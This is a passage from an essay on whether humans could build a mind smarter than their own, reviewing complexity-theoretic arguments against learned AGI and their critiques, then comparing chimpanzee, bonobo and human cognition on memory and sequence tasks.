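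The Löbian obstacle blocks the agent only because the agent refuses to act without a proof. An agent that accepted good evidence instead could build the same successor. Humans have always built things on this basis, and teachers train gifted pupils without proof that they will reason soundly. Someone might reasonably want more assurance before making a mind much more intelligent than any human, but this reason for caution would not show that people lack the ability to make one.

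### The intractability argument

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human is possible in principle. But they offer a proof that nobody can find such a program by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

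They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what humans do in them. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. In the formal version of her problem, each situation s is a string of n binary digits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, some smaller set B_s contains those that would be human-like in situation s. A distribution D determines which situations and behaviours turn up in her samples. She must find a program A, no longer than a given length K, such that

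Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction is how often it would do so by choosing at random, and ε(n) is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and A has to do only slightly better than that. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with a probability that isn't negligible. Both the margin and this probability may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

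Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable. Roughly, this means that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Small cases might be manageable, but the time needed would soon become impossibly long as n increased.

Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data are pairs, each made up of a string of n binary digits and a single digit to be predicted from it. Somebody guarantees that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. It sounds easy, since the two cases are so far apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. (Results of this sort depend on widely believed but unproved assumptions,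 such as P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.)

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia could give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the digits as human behaviour, then run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh data, and keep the best. If that program clearly beat chance, the perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise it almost certainly wouldn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

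Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in careless tests, and that however much it improves, it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because each of these also has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if people could make and combine the pieces in a feasible time, they could make the whole in a feasible time.

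### What the proof covers

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof switches from one distribution to another. Van Rooij and colleagues use D for the distribution of human behaviour when they describe Dr. Ingenia's task, but D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently when they feed the data from Perfect-vs-Chance into her method. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those other data. If so, it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, but computer scientists have known a similar result since the 1980s.

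Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The mathematics would be the same if the task were to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too. But neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also apply to telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is easy to learn.

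This objection seems decisive. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has. But they also made her task much harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. No human learner meets that standard either. A child learns to behave like a human from a limited sample of human behaviour, even though the child would learn nothing from most of the distributions a mathematician could construct.

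*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that "general" learning always means learning over some range of tasks. Averaged over every possible task, all learning methods do equally well, so a method can be good at some tasks only by being worse at others. An argument that general learning is impossible therefore has to specify the range of tasks.

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, and Guerzhoy thinks there are serious barriers to this. Nobody has a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and it is far from arbitrary. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Some human behaviour might be unlearnable because people can carry out any procedure, including those that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. But people do long calculations on paper, and data that included the written steps would be easier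 to learn from. If the data left out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, failing to learn from them would prove nothing of interest. A repaired proof would also have to deal with learning methods that happen to suit human behaviour, as some neural networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that such a method exists. He leaves open whether learning from human data can produce a human-like mind, and this seems right.

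Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a different objection, which is that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human-level language. If it is intractable for any physical process to produce such creatures, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second option is not quite absurd, because nobody would be around to wonder about it on the planets where it didn't happen, but it requires believing in an enormous coincidence. The objection counts against the broader conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues that remaking human-level minds is intractable, but not against the narrower claim about learning from human behaviour, since evolution had no human behaviour to learn from.

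Even a correct proof would not settle Kelly's question. AI-by-Learning rewards a program for doing what humans would do, and a mind more intelligent than ours would often do something else. A chess program that found winning moves no human would consider would score lower for playing them. People can also train machines on signals that don't come from human behaviour, such as the result of a game. And the proof does not refer to Dr. Ingenia's intelligence. If it ruled out success for her, it would also rule it out for any engineer, human or not, who had to learn from the same data, so it could not identify anything that humans in particular lack.

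### Undecidability and mathematical models

Perhaps people could build a more intelligent mind but never establish that they had. One argument for this uses Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. On this argument, if intelligence is such a property, nobody could ever tell whether a machine was intelligent. The physicist Matthew Fox disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), concluding that Rice's theorem does not in general apply to traits of machines such as being intelligent or moral. It therefore need not be logically impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has them.

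Another, simpler answer, similar to Guerzhoy's objection, is that a maker only needs to judge the few machines it builds, and a procedure can do that without working for every possible program. Often the maker can judge a machine by a checkable result, such as winning a game, without examining its code.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the more radical argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. It considers the reply that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Fox argues for something close to this. He thinks that, according to current physics, no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute given enough time.

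That reply shows at most that a suitable program exists, and people might still be unable to find it. But the impossibility thesis also has a weakness, because it assumes that a maker needs an adequate mathematical model of the mind it is making, and evolution produced minds without one.

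## How do chimpanzees and humans compare on the same tests?

Experiments can partly test Kelly's contrast between humans and chimpanzees. If humans have a mental capacity that chimpanzees lack and that designing minds requires, it should show in what the two species can do. Psychologists have given both species the same tests, and chimpanzees do as well as humans or better on some of them.

### Apes and toddlers

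Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made one of the broadest comparisons in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children had been talking for about a year but had not yet learned to read or started school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world (space, quantities and causes), and six concerned the social world, such as following another person's gaze or learning from a demonstration.

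On the physical tasks the chimpanzees and the children both averaged about 68 percent, and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks the children averaged 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 percent and the orangutans 33 percent. Individual tasks varied much more than this:

| Task | Children (% correct) | Chimpanzees (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a stick to get a reward that is out of reach | 23 | 74 |
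| Keeping track of a hidden reward as it changes places | 57 | 70 |
| Comparing quantities after an addition | 64 | 69 |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85 | 61 |
| Telling a useful tool from a useless one | 71 | 61 |
| Gesturing to show where a reward is | 72 | 74 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 |
| Solving a problem after watching the solution | 86 | 10 |

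The chimpanzees were three times as likely as the children to succeed with the stick, but the children did better on the causal tasks that required a judgement before they touched anything. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, but they acknowledged that the difference might instead be an ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

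The last task in the table makes up a third of the social score but consists of only three trials. Without it, the social gap between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

Guessing also narrows the differences between the physical scores. Suppose a reward is always in one of two places. An animal that knows the answer 40 percent of the time and guesses otherwise will score 70 percent, while one that knows it 60 percent of the time will score 80 percent, so guessing halves the difference between them. Participants could succeed by guessing on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which may explain part of the contrast between the two domains.

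Equal scores don't mean that the two species have equal abilities, because the humans tested were toddlers. A ten-year-old chimpanzee has finished much of its development, while a child of two and a half has hardly started.

Other animals have since taken versions of the same tests. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted them for eight hand-raised ravens, which answered with their beaks. The ravens did about as well as the apes on tasks involving quantities and causes and on all three kinds of social task, but not on spatial tasks. They had most of these skills by the age of four months. Pika and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which macaques and baboons scored much like the great apes. If monkeys, apes and ravens all get similar scores, the tests probably miss many of the differences between minds, possibly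 including some of those between chimpanzees and toddlers.

### Ayumu

The most famous case of a chimpanzee beating humans involves working memory, the small amount of information that a mind can hold and use at one moment. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa trained six chimpanzees at Kyoto University, three mothers and their young, to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order wherever they appeared on a screen. In a harder version, white squares covered the other numerals as soon as the chimpanzee touched the lowest one, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. The young generally did better than their mothers, and the best was a five-year-old called Ayumu.

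Inoue and Matsuzawa tested chimpanzees and nine university students by showing them five numerals for a fixed time and then covering the numerals. At 650 milliseconds, the students and a chimpanzee named Ayumu each got about 80 percent of the sequences right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eye to scan the screen, the students fell to about 40 percent while Ayumu stayed near 80, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student, and her accuracy also fell as the time got shorter. Matsuzawa later told a scientific meeting that chimpanzees "have a better working memory than us", The Independent reported.

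That claim goes well beyond one young chimpanzee's results on one task. The comparison was also unequal, because Ayumu had spent years working with numerals on a screen and the students had no practice. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched his accuracy after practising. In another experiment, published in 2010, two university students substantially outperformed him after practice.

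Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, turned the task into an online game, which about 170 people played. Sixty-six of them came within 5 percentage points of Ayumu's score with five numerals at 210 milliseconds or less. However, this version was easier because the numerals always ran from 1 upwards without gaps, and the 66 were the players who had done best with five numerals overall. People struggled with more numerals. The best player at nine got only 18 percent of trials right, whereas chimpanzees reportedly get about 80 percent right at eight. Roberts and Quillinan therefore still think that Ayumu is better than humans at this task. They may be right, but half of their players completed 24 trials or fewer, so the game doesn't show how well people could do with as much training as Ayumu had.

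Later work from Kyoto suggests that Ayumu's skill was narrow. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, describe nearly four years of training in which the same six animals moved on to two-digit numerals. Ayumu once touched all the numerals from 1 to 17 in the correct order. But when squares covered the numerals after the first touch, his scores depended greatly on which numerals he had to remember. He got 86 percent of trials right with five numerals between 1 and 9, not all consecutive, but only 8 percent with five between 1 and 19. He knew the order of the larger numerals, because he scored 84 percent when they stayed in view.

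Ayumu may have remembered the single digits so well because he had seen them so often, or he may not have looked at the harder displays for long enough. When four numerals stayed in view, people took longer to start if more of the numerals had two digits, but Ayumu always started after about 0.6 or 0.7 seconds. The humans in this study did not take the memory version, so we don't know how much the larger numerals would have lowered their scores.

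Muramatsu and Matsuzawa also say that another chimpanzee, Pal, understands the decimal system as well as humans do, since she made no mistakes when all four numerals on the screen had two digits. This is weak evidence. Only 210 of the 3,876 possible sets of four numerals have only two-digit numerals, so a session of 50 random trials would contain about three of them. Pal could also have ignored the 1 at the front of each numeral and used only the second digit, as the researchers suggest the chimpanzees might sometimes have done.

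### Two items or seven

Estimates of how much a chimpanzee can hold in mind vary widely. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put it at 2 ± 1 items, compared with 7 ± 2 for humans. Read first based the chimpanzee figure on how chimpanzees crack nuts, which requires them to manage a nut, a hammer stone and an anvil together. Read and colleagues argue that children's working memory grows roughly linearly from infancy to about seven items at age twelve. A chimpanzee would then be about level with a child of four or five.

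The psychologist George Miller proposed the human figure in 1956. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, notes that later research revised it to 4 ± 1 "chunks", or groups of information treated as single items. Someone who knows the date 1066, for example, can hold its four digits as one chunk. Miller's larger figure seems to depend partly on tricks such as grouping and silent repetition. If two items is the right figure for a chimpanzee that uses no such tricks, it is fairer to compare it with four, and much of the apparent gap disappears.

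Read and colleagues hold that even the numeral experiments fit a span of 2 ± 1. If squares cover all five numerals and Ayumu remembers only where the lowest two were, he has to guess the order of the other three. There are six possible orders, so he will be right one time in six. If he remembers three, he will be right half the time, and if he remembers four, he will always be right. To score 79 percent, he must therefore remember four on most trials, unless he can take in several numerals as one chunk, perhaps as a kind of picture. Without such chunking, four is more than a span of 2 ± 1 allows.

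Ayumu's apparent span depends on the symbols, since the same arithmetic gives a span of one instead of four when the numerals go up to 19. With four of these numerals on the screen, three disappear after the first touch, and he was right 48 percent of the time. He would have scored about that well by remembering only the next numeral and guessing the order of the last two.

Results differ on other tasks. Völter and colleagues (2019), in *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction*, had 13 zoo chimpanzees search for food in a set of containers, where returning to one they had already searched wasted effort. The best remembered at least four of their earlier choices, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. Read and colleagues reinterpret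 these results too as showing a span of about two. Whatever their exact span, the chimpanzees, unlike humans, did not use a search strategy to make the task easier, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*. A person might search the row from left to right and so have to remember only one place.

*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (Balakhonov and Rose, 2017) estimated that two crows could hold about four items in mind, close to the figure for monkeys on a similar task. It would be odd if chimpanzees could hold only two items when crows, monkeys and humans can hold four, so the estimates are probably not on the same scale. Some tasks require an animal only to recognise or locate things it has just seen, while others require it to combine them or keep changing the list.

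A recent experiment, reported by Frick, McEwen and Seed in *Chimpanzees' working memory is not affected by the presence and activity of zoo visitors* (2025), shows how much harder chimpanzees find it to update even a single item in memory. The researchers hid a grape in one of four corner boxes on a square grid, sometimes turned the grid in full view, and let the chimpanzee choose a box after eight seconds. Of the eight chimpanzees tested at Edinburgh Zoo, five scored between 60 and 76 percent. The other three scored between 31 and 35 percent, only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. An earlier version, with longer delays and a cover that sometimes hid the boxes as they turned, was so hard that the first two chimpanzees scored 20 and 30 percent and began to lose interest.

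Chimpanzees certainly have working memory. Humans probably have some advantage in holding several things in mind and working on them, but the evidence doesn't support a precise ratio. In Ayumu's task, all the numerals appear at once, and Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) stress in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* that remembering things that arrive one after another may be different.

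### Brains

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's, according to Herrmann and colleagues. Pika and colleagues report that it has about 86 billion neurons, and that primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size. But brain size is a poor guide across distant species, since songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with equally large brains. This may help explain how a raven can match an ape on so many tasks.

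The shape of the brain has changed as well as its size. *The prefrontal cortex* (Levy, 2023) reviews research on the region behind the forehead that people need for planning and resisting impulses. Patients with severe damage there may grasp a doctor's hands even after the doctor has told them not to, and say they can't help it. The region has the same general layout in monkeys and humans, and monkeys show simple forms of most abilities that depend on it. In humans it has become much larger, apparently most at the very front. Levy connects this growth with a larger working memory, a greater ability to link distant ideas, and more abstract thought.

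This makes it plausible that humans have more of something other primates already have, but doesn't show it. Anatomists disagree about where the prefrontal cortex begins and ends, and most of the comparisons involve rhesus monkeys rather than chimpanzees. A bigger brain also doesn't translate directly into a bigger memory span. Manrique, Read and Walker cite evidence in *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory* that human working memory develops in ways independent of brain size.

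### Problems with the comparison

People design the tests and usually give them, which could put apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference between apes partnered with a human and apes partnered with another ape. They also found that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness does not explain the low social scores. But they also note that dogs, which humans have bred to live alongside them, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. The social tasks may therefore partly measure how readily an animal takes cues from humans, not only how well it understands minds.

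Motivation is another problem. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa report that Ai learned to make an easy mistake on purpose when she saw a difficult trial, so that she could move on to the next one. Another of the Kyoto chimpanzees, Pan, sometimes left her food rewards uneaten, and in hot weather liked to sit in the air-conditioned test room without taking part. A low score from either chimpanzee might be a poor measure of her ability.

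At Edinburgh Zoo, 11 chimpanzees began training for the grid task and 8 reached the test. The other three failed the training or would not engage with the apparatus. This kind of selection probably makes published scores higher than those of a typical chimpanzee. It matters even more in the numeral studies, where claims about chimpanzee memory are based mainly on one animal out of six. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* describes nine tasks for a larger sample of 55 sanctuary chimpanzees, but they were also captive.

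Captivity can raise or lower a chimpanzee's scores. The Kyoto chimpanzees had years of teaching that wild chimpanzees don't get, and they learned things that are of no use in the wild. But the humans in these experiments had grown up with language, and the adults also with numerals and computers. Even the German toddlers had already had a year of conversation. Researchers can raise a chimpanzee among people, but they can't ethically raise a child without any human culture to see how it would score. The tests therefore compare chimpanzees with humans who have already had a great deal of help from their culture.

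### What chimpanzees make

Wild chimpanzees make tools. Jane Goodall saw them fishing for termites at Gombe, in Tanzania, in 1960. Inference's *Primate Memory* describes a chimpanzee called Fotaiu who bit a plant stalk down to about half a metre, stripped off its leaves, and used it to scoop up algae floating on a pond. This resembles design by understanding in a small way, since each change made the stalk better for the job, but she may have learned the whole routine from others.

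Apes can also solve some problems that are new to them. In one experiment, the task is to float a peanut to the top of a narrow tube by adding water. The original researchers thought chimpanzees did as well as seven-year-old children, while Read and colleagues put them level with children of about three and a half. Researchers also disagree about planning. Some apes keep or make a tool that they will need later, but Read and colleagues think the experiments show only a limited ability to choose with a future need in mind.

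Fotaiu's tool was still recognisably a stalk. Read and colleagues contrast this with the toolmaking of early humans, who could look at a block of stone and foresee a hand-axe that looked nothing like it. Great apes seem to lack the imagination for this. Nobody has seen a chimpanzee make something that works by itself, such as a trap, or draw a plan of something that does not exist yet. Nor has anyone seen one build several versions of a device, compare how well they work and base new ones on the best, which would be a simple form of deliberate design by search.

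None of these experiments tests for such abilities directly. Herrmann and colleagues' tool tasks involve using a tool or choosing between tools, not inventing one. In Kyoto, people chose the symbols, built the equipment and divided the training into steps small enough for a chimpanzee to learn.

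## Is the human difference one ingredient, more capacity, or culture?

Chimpanzees match toddlers at many practical tasks, yet they do not seem to design things as people do. The reason for this gap affects how likely it is that humans are missing something too. If one new mental component set humans apart from other apes, a mind better than ours might need another component that no human has. If humans have more of the abilities that apes have, they may only need more of those same abilities. And if people owe most of their achievements to what they learn from each other, then no one has to be able to design a mind alone, just as no one builds an airliner alone.

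### Recursion, relations and shared intention

Many researchers have looked for one new ability that made the rest of human thinking possible. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi call proposals for such an ability "silver bullets" and argue against all of them.

Recursion is probably the best-known candidate for a single ingredient. It means putting a structure inside another of the same kind, as when "It is raining" becomes part of "Mary thinks that it is raining". That sentence can go inside another, and in principle the nesting can continue without limit. In practice people soon reach a limit, and most struggle with "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which puts one clause inside another only twice.

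It is hard to tell whether animals are capable of recursion. Researchers trained two crows to peck brackets in nested orders such as {()}. The crows then pecked new combinations in nested order more often than in other orders. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) reports a simpler explanation from other researchers. The brackets that belonged at the end always had a box around them, so the crows could learn to leave those until later, and each opening bracket could then prompt them to peck its usual partner. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* reports that chimpanzees' actions with stone tools have a nested structure, and that its complexity overlaps with that of early human toolmaking. Recursion in action may therefore be older than humans, even if recursion in language is not.

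Another candidate is relational reasoning. Seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires comparing two relations. Apes and children under five often fail at such tasks, but chimpanzees that have learned to use tokens for "same" and "different" can pass some of them. No amount of help could make up for a missing special ingredient, so if tokens can make up for what apes lack, it is not a special ingredient.

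Shared intention, the ability to pursue a common goal with someone while attending to the same things, would explain why toddlers are far ahead of chimpanzees on social tasks but level with them on physical ones. It would also help explain how children learn so much from adults. But Cantlon and Piantadosi cite evidence of at least simple forms of joint attention, cooperation and teaching in other primates.

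Their main objection to silver bullets is that each explains its own field and little else. An instinct for grammar would not help people make tools, and an instinct for reading other people's intentions would not help much with mathematics. Neither would explain why humans learn faster even on tasks with arbitrary wooden blocks. This is a fair criticism of theories about grammar or social life, but it has less force against theories that propose a more basic ability that language, planning and toolmaking all require, such as memory for the order of events.

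### Memory for order

People have to remember order to distinguish "killer whale" from "whale killer", follow a recipe, or tell a cause from its effect. In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) proposed that other animals have no accurate general memory for order, although some, such as songbirds, have special adaptations for particular kinds of sequence. They collected 108 experiments in which 14 species of birds and mammals had to tell one series of lights or sounds from another.

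Rats can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials, but may need thousands to tell A followed by B (AB) from B followed by A (BA). In one experiment, pigeons took about 1,000 trials per sequence to distinguish AB from AA, BA and BB with 85 percent accuracy. People exceeded 95 percent on the same test within 25 trials per sequence.

Ghirlanda and colleagues think that animals do not store order at all. On their model, each stimulus leaves a trace whose strength, m, grows towards 1 while the stimulus is present and fades towards 0 afterwards:

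m′ = r_up(1 − m) while the stimulus is present,

m′ = −r_down m once it has gone.

Here m′ is the rate at which the trace changes, and r_up and r_down are constants that set how fast it grows and fades. Suppose that a colour on a screen closes 60 percent of the gap between its trace and 1, and that its trace halves while another colour is showing. Blue followed by yellow then leaves a blue trace of 0.3 and a yellow trace of 0.6. The model uses the distance between two sequences' pairs of traces to predict how easily an animal can tell the sequences apart.

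| Sequence | Blue trace | Yellow trace | Distance from blue–yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, yellow | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Yellow, yellow | 0 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Yellow, blue | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Blue, blue | 0.84 | 0 | 0.81 |

An animal with this kind of memory should find it hardest to tell blue–yellow from yellow–yellow and easiest to tell blue–yellow from blue–blue. Animals show this pattern, whereas people learn all these distinctions about equally fast. Across 68 data sets, the model's predictions were off by about 6 percent on average, which is impressive, though Ghirlanda and colleagues had fitted the constants to the data.

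### Four bonobos and five students

None of the 108 experiments tested great apes, so Lind and colleagues tested four male bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. A screen turned blue or yellow for a second and, after a short gap, turned blue or yellow again. Two buttons then appeared. If we call the colours A and B, the left button earned food after AB, and the right button earned food after AA, BA or BB. The researchers planned for half the sequences to be AB.

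Each bonobo did at least 2,300 trials. Over the last 120, they averaged 46 to 52 percent correct on each of the four sequences, which is what guessing would give. Five students in New York did the same task with happy faces as the reward instead of food, and their instructions didn't mention order. They reached the target of 80 percent correct over 20 trials after 20 to 28 trials.

One bonobo, Kanzi, scored between 61 and 63 percent on every sequence over the whole experiment, but he may not have learned anything about the colours. After a wrong answer, the same sequence came up again until he got it right, and Lind and colleagues counted these repeats in his score. An ape that guessed on each new sequence and switched buttons after a mistake would score 67 percent without looking at the colours, because it would be right twice for every time it was wrong.

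The bonobos also missed an easier solution. An ape that remembered only the second colour, and pressed left whenever it was B, would be wrong only on BB and so right on about five out of six new sequences. Kanzi and another bonobo, Teco, could pick out a colour that had just disappeared from a choice of two 85 and 88 percent of the time, though after ten seconds they did no better than chance. Their failure with sequences is therefore probably not just a failure to remember order. They may never have worked out what the task was about, and the repeats may have made this harder because the shortcut failed each time BB came up.

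The students could have reached 80 percent with the same shortcut. But the people who took the pigeons' test scored too high for the shortcut to explain, so there is little doubt that humans can learn the order itself.

Lind and colleagues also tried to test the fading-trace model directly. Kanzi and Teco learned to look at a picture and then choose it from a set of four. Occasionally they saw two pictures in a row and then chose from a set that included both. If memories are fading traces, the apes should choose a picture more often the longer it was shown. How long the pictures were shown made no reliable difference, and Lind and colleagues acknowledged that the test was uninformative. Both apes chose the second picture about three times as often as the first. A fading trace would explain this, but so would a habit of choosing whichever picture came last.

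Four animals and one type of task are a small basis for a claim about all apes. Kanzi is also an unusual ape, because he learned to communicate with people through symbols. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that he could tell "Put the tomato in the oil" from "Put some oil in the tomato". This suggests some sensitivity to order, although a fading trace might be enough to show which noun came last. He had trouble with "Fetch the tomato and the oil", which required treating two things as one group.

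Kanzi also took part in a more recent experiment with bonobos and macaques, reported in *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* (Antoun, Murugan and colleagues, 2026). He and two macaques learned to touch a rounded, a squared and a pointed shape in that order. Sometimes an ambiguous shape, such as one that was half rounded and half squared, replaced one of the three. People who have seen such a shape in the rounded position tend to classify it as rounded afterwards, but its position had no such effect on the three animals. Three other bonobos started the experiment but did not complete the training.

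### When the order makes sense

Remembering that blue came before yellow is of no use to a bonobo outside the laboratory. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a task in which the order had a visible purpose. An experimenter dropped two items into an upright tube that stood on a box. If a paper towel went in before the food, it blocked the tube and kept the food within reach. If the food went in first, it fell into the box and was lost. The chimpanzee could point to the tube or settle for a less attractive reward elsewhere. In an arbitrary version, the same order only signalled that there was food in a separate box.

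Five chimpanzees reached the test in the cause-and-effect version. None passed within the planned 300 trials, but one, Masindi, passed after 324. Reindl and colleagues contrast this with the bonobos, who had not passed after well over 2,000 trials. They could not make the more useful comparison, between the cause-and-effect and arbitrary versions, because neither of the two chimpanzees that reached the arbitrary test completed it.

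The results for children are clearer. Those who saw cause and effect got 78 percent right, and those with the arbitrary version got 52 percent. Children didn't do as well without the causal link as with it until they were 11. Reindl and colleagues suggest that people learn from their culture to treat events as sequences, so adults come to such a test already partly knowing what to look for. This seems plausible, but the children had only 12 test trials. A child still guessing after 12 might well succeed after 50, so the result doesn't show that children and bonobos have the same ability.

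In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied that no chimpanzee had passed in the time allowed and that humans still learned much faster. They also objected that Reindl and colleagues had not considered whether fading memory traces could explain the apes' performance. Reindl and colleagues accept that a large gap remains.

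Other primates can learn sequences of actions. In *The Lifetime of Sequential Memory Traces in the Absence of Language*, Ordonez Magro, Pinto Arata and colleagues (2025) had baboons touch a red circle as it moved between three places on a screen. The baboons got faster at the second and third steps of a recurring sequence, even with six random sequences between repetitions. Wen, Neumann and colleagues (2025) report in *Non-human primates can flexibly learn serial sequences and reorder context-dependent object sequences* that macaques can learn to choose five objects in a set order.

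Lind and Jon-And argue that action sequences do not require a memory for order, because the result of each step can prompt the next. A nut on an anvil prompts a chimpanzee to pick up a stone, and a stone in the hand prompts it to strike. They may be right about many cases, but *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) disputes their wider claims about what animals lack. It argues that mammals and birds can simulate events in their minds, so any limit on their handling of sequences must be narrower than Lind and Jon-And suppose.

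Humans learn arbitrary sequences far more quickly than any other animal tested so far. It is much less certain that the difference arises because apes lack a component that humans have. Slow learning, poor memory for single items and not knowing what to attend to could all contribute.

### More of the same

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that humans have much the same mental systems as other primates, such as memory, attention and learning, but a greater information capacity, which means they can store more information and send more of it between these systems in a given time. They attribute this increase to a greater density of neurons in the cortex, which could have evolved without any new component.

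If they are right, other species should have some success at everything people have claimed is uniquely human. The evidence on relational reasoning and joint attention fits this. So does an experiment with a three-stage puzzle box. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages from others, but only children, aged three and four, imitated all three.

Their theory also predicts that humans will do better than other animals on very simple tests of learning and memory, where no special skill could help. In one such test, the animal sees three objects and finds food under the one that differs. Six-year-olds took about 100 trials to reach 90 percent correct, and children between three and five took about 200. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800.

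The third prediction, and the most important for Kelly's question, is that a small increase in capacity can sometimes produce a new type of ability. To show how, Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that generates a sequence, a simple form of description length. For example, the model can describe abbabbabb as "repeat abb three times" and then extend the pattern. They compared every possible sequence with its shortest rule. For short sequences, the rule was generally no shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Once the model had room for more than four or five items, it could find rules and apply them to longer sequences, even though its way of reasoning had not changed.

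Exactly where this happens must depend on the operations the model starts with. Cantlon and Piantadosi also give a simpler example, the sequence ABAB, in which the repetition becomes visible only at the fourth letter. This is less convincing, because a learner that remembered only one letter at a time could notice that B follows A and A follows B, and so continue the pattern indefinitely. ABBA is a better example, because seeing that CDDC has the same form requires remembering the first letter long enough to compare it with the fourth.

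Cantlon and Piantadosi count memory for order as part of general capacity, and cite the analysis of 108 experiments in support of their own theory, so the bonobos' failure doesn't favour either explanation. Two other facts suggest that something besides capacity is involved. First, even the lowest estimates allow an ape to hold about two items in mind, so lack of room is an odd reason for failing to learn a sequence of two colours. Second, if capacity were all that mattered, species with more of it should learn sequences faster, but Ghirlanda and colleagues found no clear differences between species. Neither fact is decisive, because the tasks varied a great deal and the data included only one dolphin. Cantlon and Piantadosi could also reply that apes have room for two colours but forget them too quickly.

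A bigger weakness of the theory is that nobody can yet measure information capacity directly, as Cantlon and Piantadosi admit. They write that evolution doubled it in humans, but they also cite an estimate that people can remember 50 times as much as baboons. These figures may describe different things, but without an agreed measure, researchers can too easily explain any animal's failure by saying the task needed more capacity than the animal had. Still, the theory accounts for the breadth of the human advantage better than recursion or shared intention does.

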